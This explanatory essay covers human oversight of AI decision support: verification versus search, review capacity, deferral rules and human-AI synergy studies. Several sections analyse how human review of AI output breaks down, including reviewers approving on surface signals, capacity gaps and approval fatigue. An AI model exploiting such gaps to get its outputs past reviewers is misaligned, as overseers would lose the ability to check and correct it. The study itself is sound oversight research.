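# Human oversight of AI decision support when the machine's search outruns human checking

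## What it means for a machine's search to outrun human checking

Decision-support software recommends, ranks or scores options, while a person formally makes the decision. Hospitals, insurers, armies and delivery depots use it. At a depot, a dispatcher enters the day's addresses, a program returns a route for the van, and the dispatcher accepts, changes or rejects it. The dispatcher's approval protects the firm only if the dispatcher can tell a good route from a bad one. That ability is less certain when the program compares more routes than a person could look at in a lifetime.

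Search, the machine's part of the work, means generating and scoring many candidate answers before presenting one or a few. Checking, or verification, means establishing by any method whether a recommendation is right before anyone acts on it. The reviewer, here the dispatcher, is the person who may accept, change or reject the recommendation. A human is in the loop if the van cannot leave until the dispatcher approves the route. A human is on the loop if the program sends routes straight to the drivers while the dispatcher watches a map and can step in. If the dispatcher is away from the desk, the van waits in the first case but leaves in the second.

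### A route with 20 stops

Suppose the van has 20 stops, counting the depot, and must finish where it started. Finding the shortest such loop is the travelling salesman problem, a classic of applied mathematics. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, put the number of possible loops through n places at no more than ½(n − 1)!. The count is easy to rebuild. Fix the depot as the start. Any of 19 addresses can come next, then any of the remaining 18, and so on down to one, which makes 19 × 18 × 17 × … × 1 orders, written 19!. Each loop turns up twice in that total, once in each direction, and if every road is as long one way as the other, the two versions have the same length. Halving the total gives

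19!/2 = 60,822,550,204,416,000, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

A person who inspected one route per second, day and night, would need about 1.9 billion years.

The program shows the dispatcher one route and its length, say 84 kilometres. The dispatcher can check the length by adding up 20 distances, which takes a minute or two with a calculator. But the sum contains no information about the other routes, so it cannot show that none of them is shorter. A single shorter route would refute the program's answer, and checking that route would take only 20 more additions. Proving that the answer is the shortest means ruling out every shorter route, and nobody knows a comparably easy way to do that in general. *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes a 33-city contest in which apparently no one in the country could produce a route with a guarantee that it was the shortest. Dantzig and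 colleagues had done so for 49 cities in 1954, but they had invented new mathematics to do it.

A computer can find the shortest tour without trying every loop. *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a University of Waterloo page, disputes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve the problem for 22 cities. That figure assumes the laptop checks every loop, at roughly 800 million a second. The Waterloo group and its partners instead use one program to find a very good tour and another to calculate a length that no tour can beat. If the tour matches that length, it is optimal. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they used this method to solve the 81,998-bar problem, proving that no reordering would save even one second of walking.

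The computing time needed to find a route varies enormously. A tour of 383 mountain peaks, in the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, took 0.88 seconds to compute on a desktop machine, whereas Cook, Espinoza and colleagues used 250 years of computer time on a tour of 49,687 British pubs. A route with twenty stops is trivial by this standard, but the dispatcher cannot see that the computer has solved it. The dispatcher must either trust the software or ask for a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer without repeating the search.

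### Valid, best, and the right problem

A reviewer may have to check that the program's answer is valid, that it is better than the alternatives, and that the program solved the right problem.

Validity is easy to check here. The route should include every address once, return to the depot, use roads a van can take, and match the length on the screen. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, calls such checks bounded. A student can put a claimed solution back into the equation and see whether it balances, even if they couldn't have found the solution themselves. Where a bounded check exists, oversight takes less work than doing the task.

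Comparing the machine's answer with the alternatives is the check that takes the most work, and at the depot it is often the least important. If the shortest route is actually 82 kilometres, the firm loses two kilometres' worth of diesel. Skipping the check is reasonable when a slightly worse answer costs that little, but it is a poor choice when the reviewer has to answer for options that never appeared on the screen, such as a gentler treatment or a target with fewer civilians nearby.

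Someone has to judge whether the shortest route is what the firm needs, and adding up distances doesn't help with that. The bakery may want its flour before six, a school street may close at half past eight, or the driver may run out of legal hours on a route that is short but slow. A proof of optimality doesn't help either, since it holds only for the problem as written. The proof for the Korean bars covers a table of 3,361,795,003 walking times, one for each pair of bars, which routing software estimated. If the tour relies on a footbridge that has since closed, it is still provably the shortest for that table, but nobody can walk it as planned.

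Mathematicians have run into the same gap. The program Lean can check every logical step of a proof written as code. But the computer scientist Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a person or an AI may translate the theorem into code incorrectly, so that Lean verifies the wrong theorem.

Osano calls checks of this last kind unbounded. For example, deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve suits a growth process takes about as much skill as building the model. Osano thinks it often takes more, because people find it easier to avoid a plausible mistake than to spot one in finished work. Osano argues for this claim without measuring it, but does cite an older study in which undergraduates, asked whether a purported proof proved its theorem, tended to judge by format and symbols rather than logic. For the depot, this argument suggests that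 whoever judges whether the program solved the right problem should be able to plan the round by hand.

### When finding is hard and checking is easy, and when it is the other way round

In the route problem, the number of possible routes is 19 × 18 × 17 and so on, but the dispatcher can check the length of any one route by adding up its distances. Many problems share this structure, and computer scientists call the class that contains them NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) gives the standard definitions: P contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently as they grow, such as sorting a list, and NP contains those for which a proposed answer is quick to verify, even if it was hard to find. "Is there a route under 80 kilometres?" belongs to NP because anyone who answers yes can produce the route for others to check.

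At the end of November 2026, it was still unknown whether every problem in NP also belongs to P. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gave 96 per cent odds that the answer is no, which would mean that for some problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one. Aaronson had lowered the estimate from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow such searches must be, then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

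Cook's *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* explains that if the answer is no, no method for finding the shortest route, or for confirming that a given route is the shortest, can keep performing well as the number of stops grows without limit. Such results concern the worst cases at ever larger sizes. A dispatcher cannot use them to judge whether tomorrow's 20 stops are hard, and the 0.88-second mountain tour is a good reason not to try.

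Checking becomes the harder step when a claim concerns all the candidates at once. A program can print "this is the shortest route" instantly, but confirming that claim for the pubs took 250 computer-years.

Checking also becomes harder than generating when nobody can write down a test for a single candidate. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed method for managing teams that work with AI, gives the example of a 20-page report that a system generates in seconds and a person needs hours to validate. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The reader must look up the references, redo the statistics and notice what is missing. This work requires the organisation's most skilled people, whose time the software was supposed to save.

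How easily a person can check a machine's answer depends mostly on the specification, the exact statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. A clerk can apply a specification such as "visits all 20 addresses in under 80 kilometres". "Gives the board a fair picture of the market" is too vague to be a specification, so whoever checks such a report has to redo much of the author's work.

### Four ways to fall behind

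The depot can illustrate each of the ways in which search gets ahead of the people who check it.

- Too many recommendations: the firm grows to 400 vans, and at three minutes a route the dispatcher needs 20 hours to review one morning's plans.
- Too little time for each: a road closes, the program reroutes a van, and the driver reaches the turning in 15 seconds.
- Too many unseen alternatives: the dispatcher sees one route out of 6 × 10¹⁶ and no trace of the ones the program discarded.
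- Reasoning beyond the reviewer's expertise: the program attaches a mathematical argument that no shorter route exists, and the dispatcher has never studied the mathematics.

A remedy for one of these limits may not help with another. Six more dispatchers would let the depot check all 400 routes by raising its review capacity, which is the number of recommendations its people can properly check in a given time. They would not help the driver at the turning, and they would not help with the mathematics if none of the seven dispatchers could follow it. All four limits concern what a reviewer is able to do, unlike automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

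In the autumn of 2026, mathematics produced extreme cases of hidden search and of reasoning that people cannot yet follow. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Reading those messages at ten seconds each would take a person 7,500 hours, close to four working years. Checking the result requires only the final proof, which Lean verified in another 17 hours.

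The finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, is too long for a person to read. Anthropic models produced it in November, and it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take 604 days, and understanding the lines would take longer. A machine has checked that the proof is valid, but people will understand why the theorem is true only a good deal later. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, because they "move only at biological speeds". Someone who had to base a further decision on the argument, and not just on the theorem, would have to wait for that understanding.

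### Two texts from 1960

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the view that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make, but he warned that this may take longer than the machine's task, in which case human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

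An off switch does not solve this problem, because someone watching a fast machine may not learn in time that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over without a sense of where the limbs are. In another example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The program does what the owner asked, so the purpose is at fault as much as the speed. Wiener argued that people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

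The argument applies most strongly to a human on the loop. A human in the loop can make the machine wait, though this causes delay. A dispatcher, for example, can keep a van in the yard while thinking. An air-defence crew with a missile on the way cannot wait, so even if their approval is required, it can involve only what a person can do in a few seconds.

The psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, was far more hopeful. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He based part of his case on a log of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he spent several hours calculating to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted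 to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one. Still, it shows that the proposed division of labour assumed an answer takes hours to prepare and seconds to judge, the reverse of the proportions for Bara's 20-page report.

Licklider also noticed the difference in speed, but he treated it mainly as a matter of expense. He thought a computer was too fast and too costly to serve one person, so many people should share it. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, and guessed that people would work in symbiosis with computers for 15 years before then, a figure that "may be 10 or 500". In some large computer-centred systems of his own day, he wrote, the operators already mainly did the work that had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

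## How work is split between people and decision-support systems

In 1951, a group of American psychologists tried to work out in advance which tasks should go to people and which to machines. But nobody had designed the jobs of the operators Licklider described in 1960, who did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

### The list of 1951

Fitts's group, which was advising on the future of air traffic control, compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements (Fitts, 1951, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*). *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. People seemed better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts for a long time, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising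 judgement. Machines seemed better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list assigns each task to the person or the program, whichever does it better. At the depot, the program would compare the routes and the dispatcher would judge whether the bakery can wait for its flour.

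Some entries in Fitts's 1951 list are out of date. Nobody had then built a machine that could reason from examples, as machine learning now does, and Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. The list also has a problem that becomes clearer as machines improve. Critics cited by de Winter and Dodou pointed out that anyone who can describe a task exactly enough to compare humans and machines can usually also build a machine to do it. On that view, the human column contains the tasks that nobody has yet specified. Fitts reached much the same conclusion, and in 1962 he called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

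De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a description of how automation proceeds, with engineers handing a task to a machine once the machine does it better. The list is less useful as advice because it treats each task separately, while moving one task to a machine changes the tasks that remain.

### Four stages and one patient

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed judging a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people involved, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

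*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), an article on European data-protection law, describes a program that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor looks at both the photograph and the classification. Suppose a clinic uses a version that does more on a patient with 40 moles. The table shows what little and full automation could mean at each stage. Some of its levels come from *Algorithms in the court*, which defines them for the work of judges.

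| Stage | Little automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The software displays all 40 photographs and offers a filter | The software selects and ranks the photographs and displays none of them |
| Analysing it | The software estimates the risk for each mole, and the doctor interprets the estimate | The software settles which moles are suspicious |
| Choosing an action | The software lists the options: biopsy, another look in three months, or nothing | The software orders a biopsy for every mole above a set risk |
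| Acting | The doctor takes the sample | A robot takes the sample |

Suppose the clinic automates the first two stages heavily and the last two hardly at all. The software picks out three moles, estimates their cancer risks at 2, 6 and 31 per cent, and recommends a biopsy of the riskiest. The doctor looks at the three photographs, agrees, and takes the sample.

If the melanoma is among the 37 moles that the software excluded two stages earlier, the doctor cannot catch it by thinking harder about the three on the screen. The route program likewise discarded routes the dispatcher never saw. The doctor formally makes the final decision, but that is only the third stage, so a hospital that wants to know how much control its doctors have needs to ask about the other stages too.

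Most of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023 had little autonomy, according to *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of surgical robots and training. A surgeon using a robot like this still controls the cutting.

### What automation leaves over

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied people who ran industrial plants. She objected that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can, then leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they could not automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automatic control fails.

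Automation prepares people worst for the task of taking over from it. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched for some years may have lost this skill. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary manual operation did, because it is usually needed when something has gone wrong. The operator also starts without a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel.

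Watching the machine is no easier, she wrote, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

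Bainbridge's argument about checking applies most directly to decision support. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more precisely, the person cannot check in real time whether it has applied its rules correctly and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to assess the result. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. One remedy is to have the computer use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even where that is less efficient. Another is practice, on the plant or a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most practice, because they so seldom get any at work.

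The 1951 report advised "great caution" about assuming that people could take over from a failed machine, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill at flying by hand. Readers mostly remembered its list of what people and machines each do better, rather than these warnings.

Unlike the industrial plant operators Bainbridge wrote about, the doctor in the skin clinic sees a case every few minutes and so has something to pay attention to. But the doctor practises approving the system's diagnoses more than making them. Researchers would need to measure how much skill doctors lose this way, because studies of plant operators cannot settle the question.

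### Whether the two do better together

Experimenters can test a division of work by comparing the person alone, the machine alone and the two combined. The result is augmentation if the combination beats the person alone, and synergy if it also beats the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

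- Hotel reviews: people alone scored 55 per cent, and people with the AI scored 69. That is 14 points of augmentation, but 4 points worse than the AI alone.
- Birds: people alone scored 81 per cent, and people with the AI scored 90. That is 9 points better than people alone and 17 points better than the AI alone.

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. A person adds the ability to tell which of two conflicting answers is right. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 0.27 × 0.45 = 12 per cent of the reviews and 0.27 × 0.19 = 5 per cent of the birds. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would then score 88 per cent on reviews and 95 per cent on birds. People working with the AI came close to that maximum on birds, but on reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.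 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at noticing when it is wrong.

To combine experiments that measure different things, such as accuracy and speed, researchers convert each result into a common unit. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two average scores as a fraction of the usual spread between individuals:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, with J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

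M₁ and M₂ are the group averages, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s is the pooled standard deviation. The factor J shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 doctors working alone average 70 points on a test, 20 doctors with software average 75.4, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 0.54 standard deviations, J is 0.98, and g is 0.53. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with software scores higher than about 70 per cent of those without it.

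In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy, g = −0.23). Synergy was +0.46 where people were better alone and −0.54 where the AI was better alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and shares almost no studies with the original. By October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation was g = 0.53, and synergy was g = −0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The same pattern in new studies of a different technology is good evidence that the 2024 result was not a fluke.

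However, the synergy figure is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, compared with 451 experiments for augmentation. Most researchers never measured the AI alone, so their results cannot show whether adding a person improved or worsened its performance. Leaving out eight outlying experiments brings the synergy figure to −0.20, still clearly below zero. Results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office.

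*AutoAnalysis* also combines a machine search with light human checking. AI agents went through 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. A model from another company checked its own sample of 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

### Divided tasks and explanations

In the update, augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Augmentation was also higher when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the arrangement made no difference.

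These results do not show that a firm can raise its performance by adding explanations. Each research team chose its own participants, task and AI, and whether to include explanations, and these choices may be correlated. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants did. If the teams that offered explanations also tended to recruit doctors or engineers, explanations would look useful even if they had no effect. The analysis tested each feature separately, so it cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together, and it did not correct for the number of tests. The link between divided tasks and synergy would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for even two tests.

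The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations or of dividing the task, though only three of its experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Dividing the work may still help, because it keeps people from second-guessing an AI on the parts it does better. A proper test would randomly assign people to divided and undivided versions of the same job.

### Who decides what in a coding session

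Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. The agent made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, which covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

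That division of work is close to what Licklider proposed, with people setting the goals and computers doing the work in between. It also leaves people a lot to check. Each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and a typical session had about four rounds. Reading the output of a typical session at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes, not counting the time needed to check it.

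People who knew the subject delegated more. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Sessions with novices ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people of intermediate skill or above. Some of this gap may come from the method, because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well can make its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code. The percentages for who made each decision don't show who would have made it better. An experiment would have to compare this division of decisions with others to show synergy.

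### What a chess player adds to a chess program

The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov also promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a program but makes the final decision on each move. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to people, programs and mixed teams. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a mixed team consistently finished on top, even though programs were already stronger than any human. The players attributed their success partly to knowing their program's weaknesses.

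Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a human-AI chess team using two programs. Maia imitates strong human amateurs, while Leela learned entirely by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

When the two team members, Maia and Leela, were similar in strength, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela alone 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team averaged between 0.48 and 0.50. It averaged 0.54 with a manager that had learned from game results which member to trust in which positions, and that never saw the suggested moves. With an "oracle" manager that could simulate how each choice would play out against this opponent, which no real player could do, the team averaged 0.80.

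The strong engine, the most instructive case for a reviewer, would have scored 0.94 at its deepest search setting by playing its own moves, but it got about half the points when it could only choose between two suggestions. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it misjudged positions because it evaluated them as if perfect play would follow, when weaker players would be making the next moves. The restriction itself must also have lowered its score, because an expert who may only pick from a short list cannot pick a good option that is missing from it.

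The researchers then kept Maia unchanged and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both practical managers still produced synergy at the first step, but neither did at the next two. The oracle continued to produce some by choosing the weaker player's move at a few very important points. The weaker player could therefore still contribute, but the practical managers could not identify when.

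These programs imitated a partnership, but a human player can do things Maia cannot, such as run several engines and compare them. There is little direct evidence about people working with today's engines, which are far stronger than Deep Blue. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 onwards and found that human–AI collaboration was among the less explored subjects. They also caution that a study in which people play better with an engine's help does not by itself show synergy.

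### Whether to remove the reviewer

If an AI does better alone than with a person who can overrule it, the obvious step is to remove the person. In the hotel experiment, the AI alone makes 270 mistakes in 1,000 reviews, and the AI with a reviewer makes 310, so a firm that adds the reviewer pays for their time and gets 40 more mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in the average experiment, using the better of the human and the AI alone would have been best, counting only what the experimenters measured. They would rather see better-designed partnerships than fewer of them, but a firm choosing today between an accurate program and the same program with a reviewer cannot wait for a better design.

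People who defend human review usually start with unusual cases. A program that is right about ordinary moles may fail on one under a tattoo, and the chess oracle suggests that a few such cases can matter a lot. But the reviewer has to recognise them, and the simulated managers failed to do this once the gap in strength had grown. If the clinic can describe the unusual cases beforehand, it can use deferral, a rule that sends those cases to a doctor and leaves the rest to the software. Bainbridge's objection then applies again, because a doctor who sees only the strangest moles gets no practice on ordinary ones, so the clinic would have to set some ordinary ones aside for practice.

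Accountability is a separate concern, since an injured patient needs someone who must answer for the decision. *The robotic PIANO* recommends that every automated function in surgery have a named supervisor, stated limits on where it may operate, a plan for handing over control and clear rights to override it. A supervisor can answer for a system without approving each of its decisions, as the head of a laboratory does for its blood tests. A reviewer who cannot check the recommendations takes the blame for decisions they had little control over. The law may also require a person to be involved, regardless of the system's accuracy.

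Accuracy scores also don't account for differences in what patients want. One patient would have a mole removed at a 2 per cent risk of cancer, while another would live with a 10 per cent risk to avoid a scar on the face. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems partly for reasons other than efficiency, including the public's refusal to accept dangerous systems with no human in them. These are strong reasons to have someone talk to the patient when choosing an action, but weak reasons to have a doctor re-read photographs that the software reads better.

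The last reply is that a system that outperforms people may not continue to do so. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2022) gives IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, as an example of full automation. The article warns that nobody knows how such systems perform in clinical settings where they have not been tested, and it calls for closely supervised pilots and continued monitoring after release. A new camera or a different group of patients could make a system perform worse than people. Similarly, if fraudsters changed their style and the hotel AI's accuracy fell from 73 to 50 per cent, it would do worse than people working alone.

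A reviewer who is right 55 per cent of the time would probably not notice a 23-point drop in the AI's accuracy by looking at one review after another, but someone comparing the AI's answers with the ground truth would. In a sample of 100 reviews, chance typically moves the score by about four points, so a drop that large would stand out. Even if the firm took its reviewer off the daily work, it would still need a person to score that sample. It would also need people to judge some of the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers, to find out whether people or the AI were now more accurate.

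## Which recommendations a person reviews, and for how long

A firm can choose which recommendations its reviewers see and how long they spend on each. Both choices draw on the same limited working hours. This approach falls between having a person approve every recommendation and having one score an occasional sample.

### Ten times too many recommendations

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the problem with two rates. G is the number of decisions needing approval that a system generates in a given time, and H is the number that can be reviewed in the same time. The paper is about software teams where AI agents write code changes and a person approves them, but the two rates apply to any queue.

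Suppose an insurer's software makes 600 recommendations a day, and two reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. That gives them 720 minutes in total, or 72 seconds per recommendation. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, they can check only 60 recommendations a day, so the software makes ten times as many recommendations (G) as they can check (H). Checking every recommendation properly would take 20 reviewers.

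Now suppose 12 of the 600 recommendations are wrong, and a proper check finds an error 80 per cent of the time. The number of errors caught depends on how many of them are among the 60 cases checked:

- If the firm picks the 60 at random, they contain a tenth of the errors, and the reviewers catch 12 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.96 a day.
- If a ranking puts half the errors into the 60, the reviewers catch 12 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.8 a day.

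The same two people catch five times as many errors in the same hours, though about seven a day still get through.

The firm could also review every case for 72 seconds. Two recent models differ on how much a person can find in that time. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) assume diminishing returns, with the first minute of checking more productive than the tenth. In one of their formulas, the chance of detecting an error after effort s is 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the reviewer is at finding errors. If a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an error in 12 minutes, the chance in 72 seconds is 15 per cent. Reviewing all 600 cases this way would catch 1.8 errors a day, more than spending 12 minutes on each case in a randomly selected tenth. Selecting the tenth by a ranking would catch more still if the ranking put at least about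 a fifth of the errors into it.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that understanding a decision takes a minimum amount of time. Once G exceeds H by some factor, τ, reviewers stop judging the decision and approve it on surface signs, such as a row of green ticks. If they are right, reviewers who spend 72 seconds per case would catch almost no errors. They offer no data and no value for τ, which they argue the model doesn't need. Both models could be right about different errors, since a reviewer can spot a wrong name on a form at a glance but not a drug that is wrong for this patient's kidneys. A firm could test this by timing its reviewers on cases with known errors.

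Romanchuk and Bondar use "responsibility vacuum" to mean a decision that went ahead although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. The approval log looks the same whether the reviewer read the code or only saw that the tests passed. They argue that adding automated tests makes this worse, because a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will look first at the signals that are quickest to check. Passing tests show that the code builds and does what the existing tests require, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted.

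They think the organisation has three options: slow the system down to H, make someone answerable for whole batches instead of single decisions, or let the system act alone and accept the liability. They argue that better tools and training only postpone the problem, because G can always grow. This is plausible for coding agents, because a company can run as many as it wants, but much less plausible in a hospital, where faster software does not increase the number of patients.

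### Passing on the cases the system is unsure about

The oldest selection method uses the machine's own confidence. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. The program estimates a probability for each possible answer, and it keeps the case only if the highest one is at least

1 − t, where t = (cost of passing the case on) / (cost of an error).

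In this form of Chow's rule, a correct answer costs nothing. If 12 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $12 and an uncaught error costs $200, t is 0.06, so the program should send the reviewer every case in which its confidence is below 94 per cent. Accepting an answer without review has an expected cost of $20 at 90 per cent confidence, which is more than the $12 cost of a review, and $6 at 97 per cent, which is less.

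If the reviewer misses one error in five, the threshold drops to 92.5 per cent. Let p be the probability that the program is wrong. Accepting its answer costs 200p on average, while a review costs 12 + 0.2 × 200p, and the two are equal at p = 0.075. Fewer cases are worth reviewing as reviewers become less reliable.

Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence, meaning that 94 in 100 cases assigned 94 per cent confidence should be right. The rule also doesn't account for how many cases reviewers can check. If 90 cases a day fall below the threshold, the insurer's two reviewers still have time for only 60. The insurer can instead have them review the 60 cases with the lowest confidence. Calibration then matters less, because the selection depends only on how the cases rank.

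### Allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes

A case that is hard for the program may be just as hard for the person. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed in *Predict Responsibly*, the system is trained to account for the person's abilities when choosing which cases to pass on. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to pass a case on if the person is more likely to be right than the program's best answer is.

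To apply it, a clinic first collects cases for which it has both the ground truth and a doctor's own decision. From these, the system learns to estimate how likely the program and the doctor each are to be right about a new case. Then it compares the two. With invented numbers for two photographs of moles, the method reverses both choices that a 94 per cent threshold would make:

| Photograph | Program right | Doctor right | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
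|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 70% | 60% | Doctor | Program |
| Mole under a tattoo | 95% | 99% | Program | Doctor |

(A sensible clinic would take the blurred photograph again.)

The method needs records of doctors deciding without help, and these stop accumulating once doctors see only the cases the system passes on. Huang and colleagues point out that it also usually treats the person's accuracy as fixed. In their own model, workers choose how hard to check by weighing the benefit to themselves against the effort.

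With random selection, one case in 50 is wrong, so an insurer's reviewer who finds 80 per cent of errors does about 62 checks, or more than 12 hours of work, for each one found. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has little reason to keep checking, even before approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes after many correct recommendations, sets in. A more accurate program weakens the incentive further, and Huang and colleagues show that improving the AI can therefore leave the institution worse off with some workers. With the good ranking, a reviewer finds an error about every two and a half hours, so ranking may improve the checking itself as well as the choice of cases, although their model does not include ranking.

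### High stakes and decisions that someone can undo

None of these rules considers how serious an error would be. A firm can do so by multiplying the probability of an error by its cost. A 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a $350 blood test has an expected cost of $70, while a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a $100,000 operation has an expected cost of $1,000. The operation should therefore go to the reviewer first, even though the program is much less likely to be wrong about it.

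Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record in one class doesn't count as evidence about another, and some actions always need approval. Jarmak also distinguishes a review that can stop an action from one that only records an objection while the action goes ahead.

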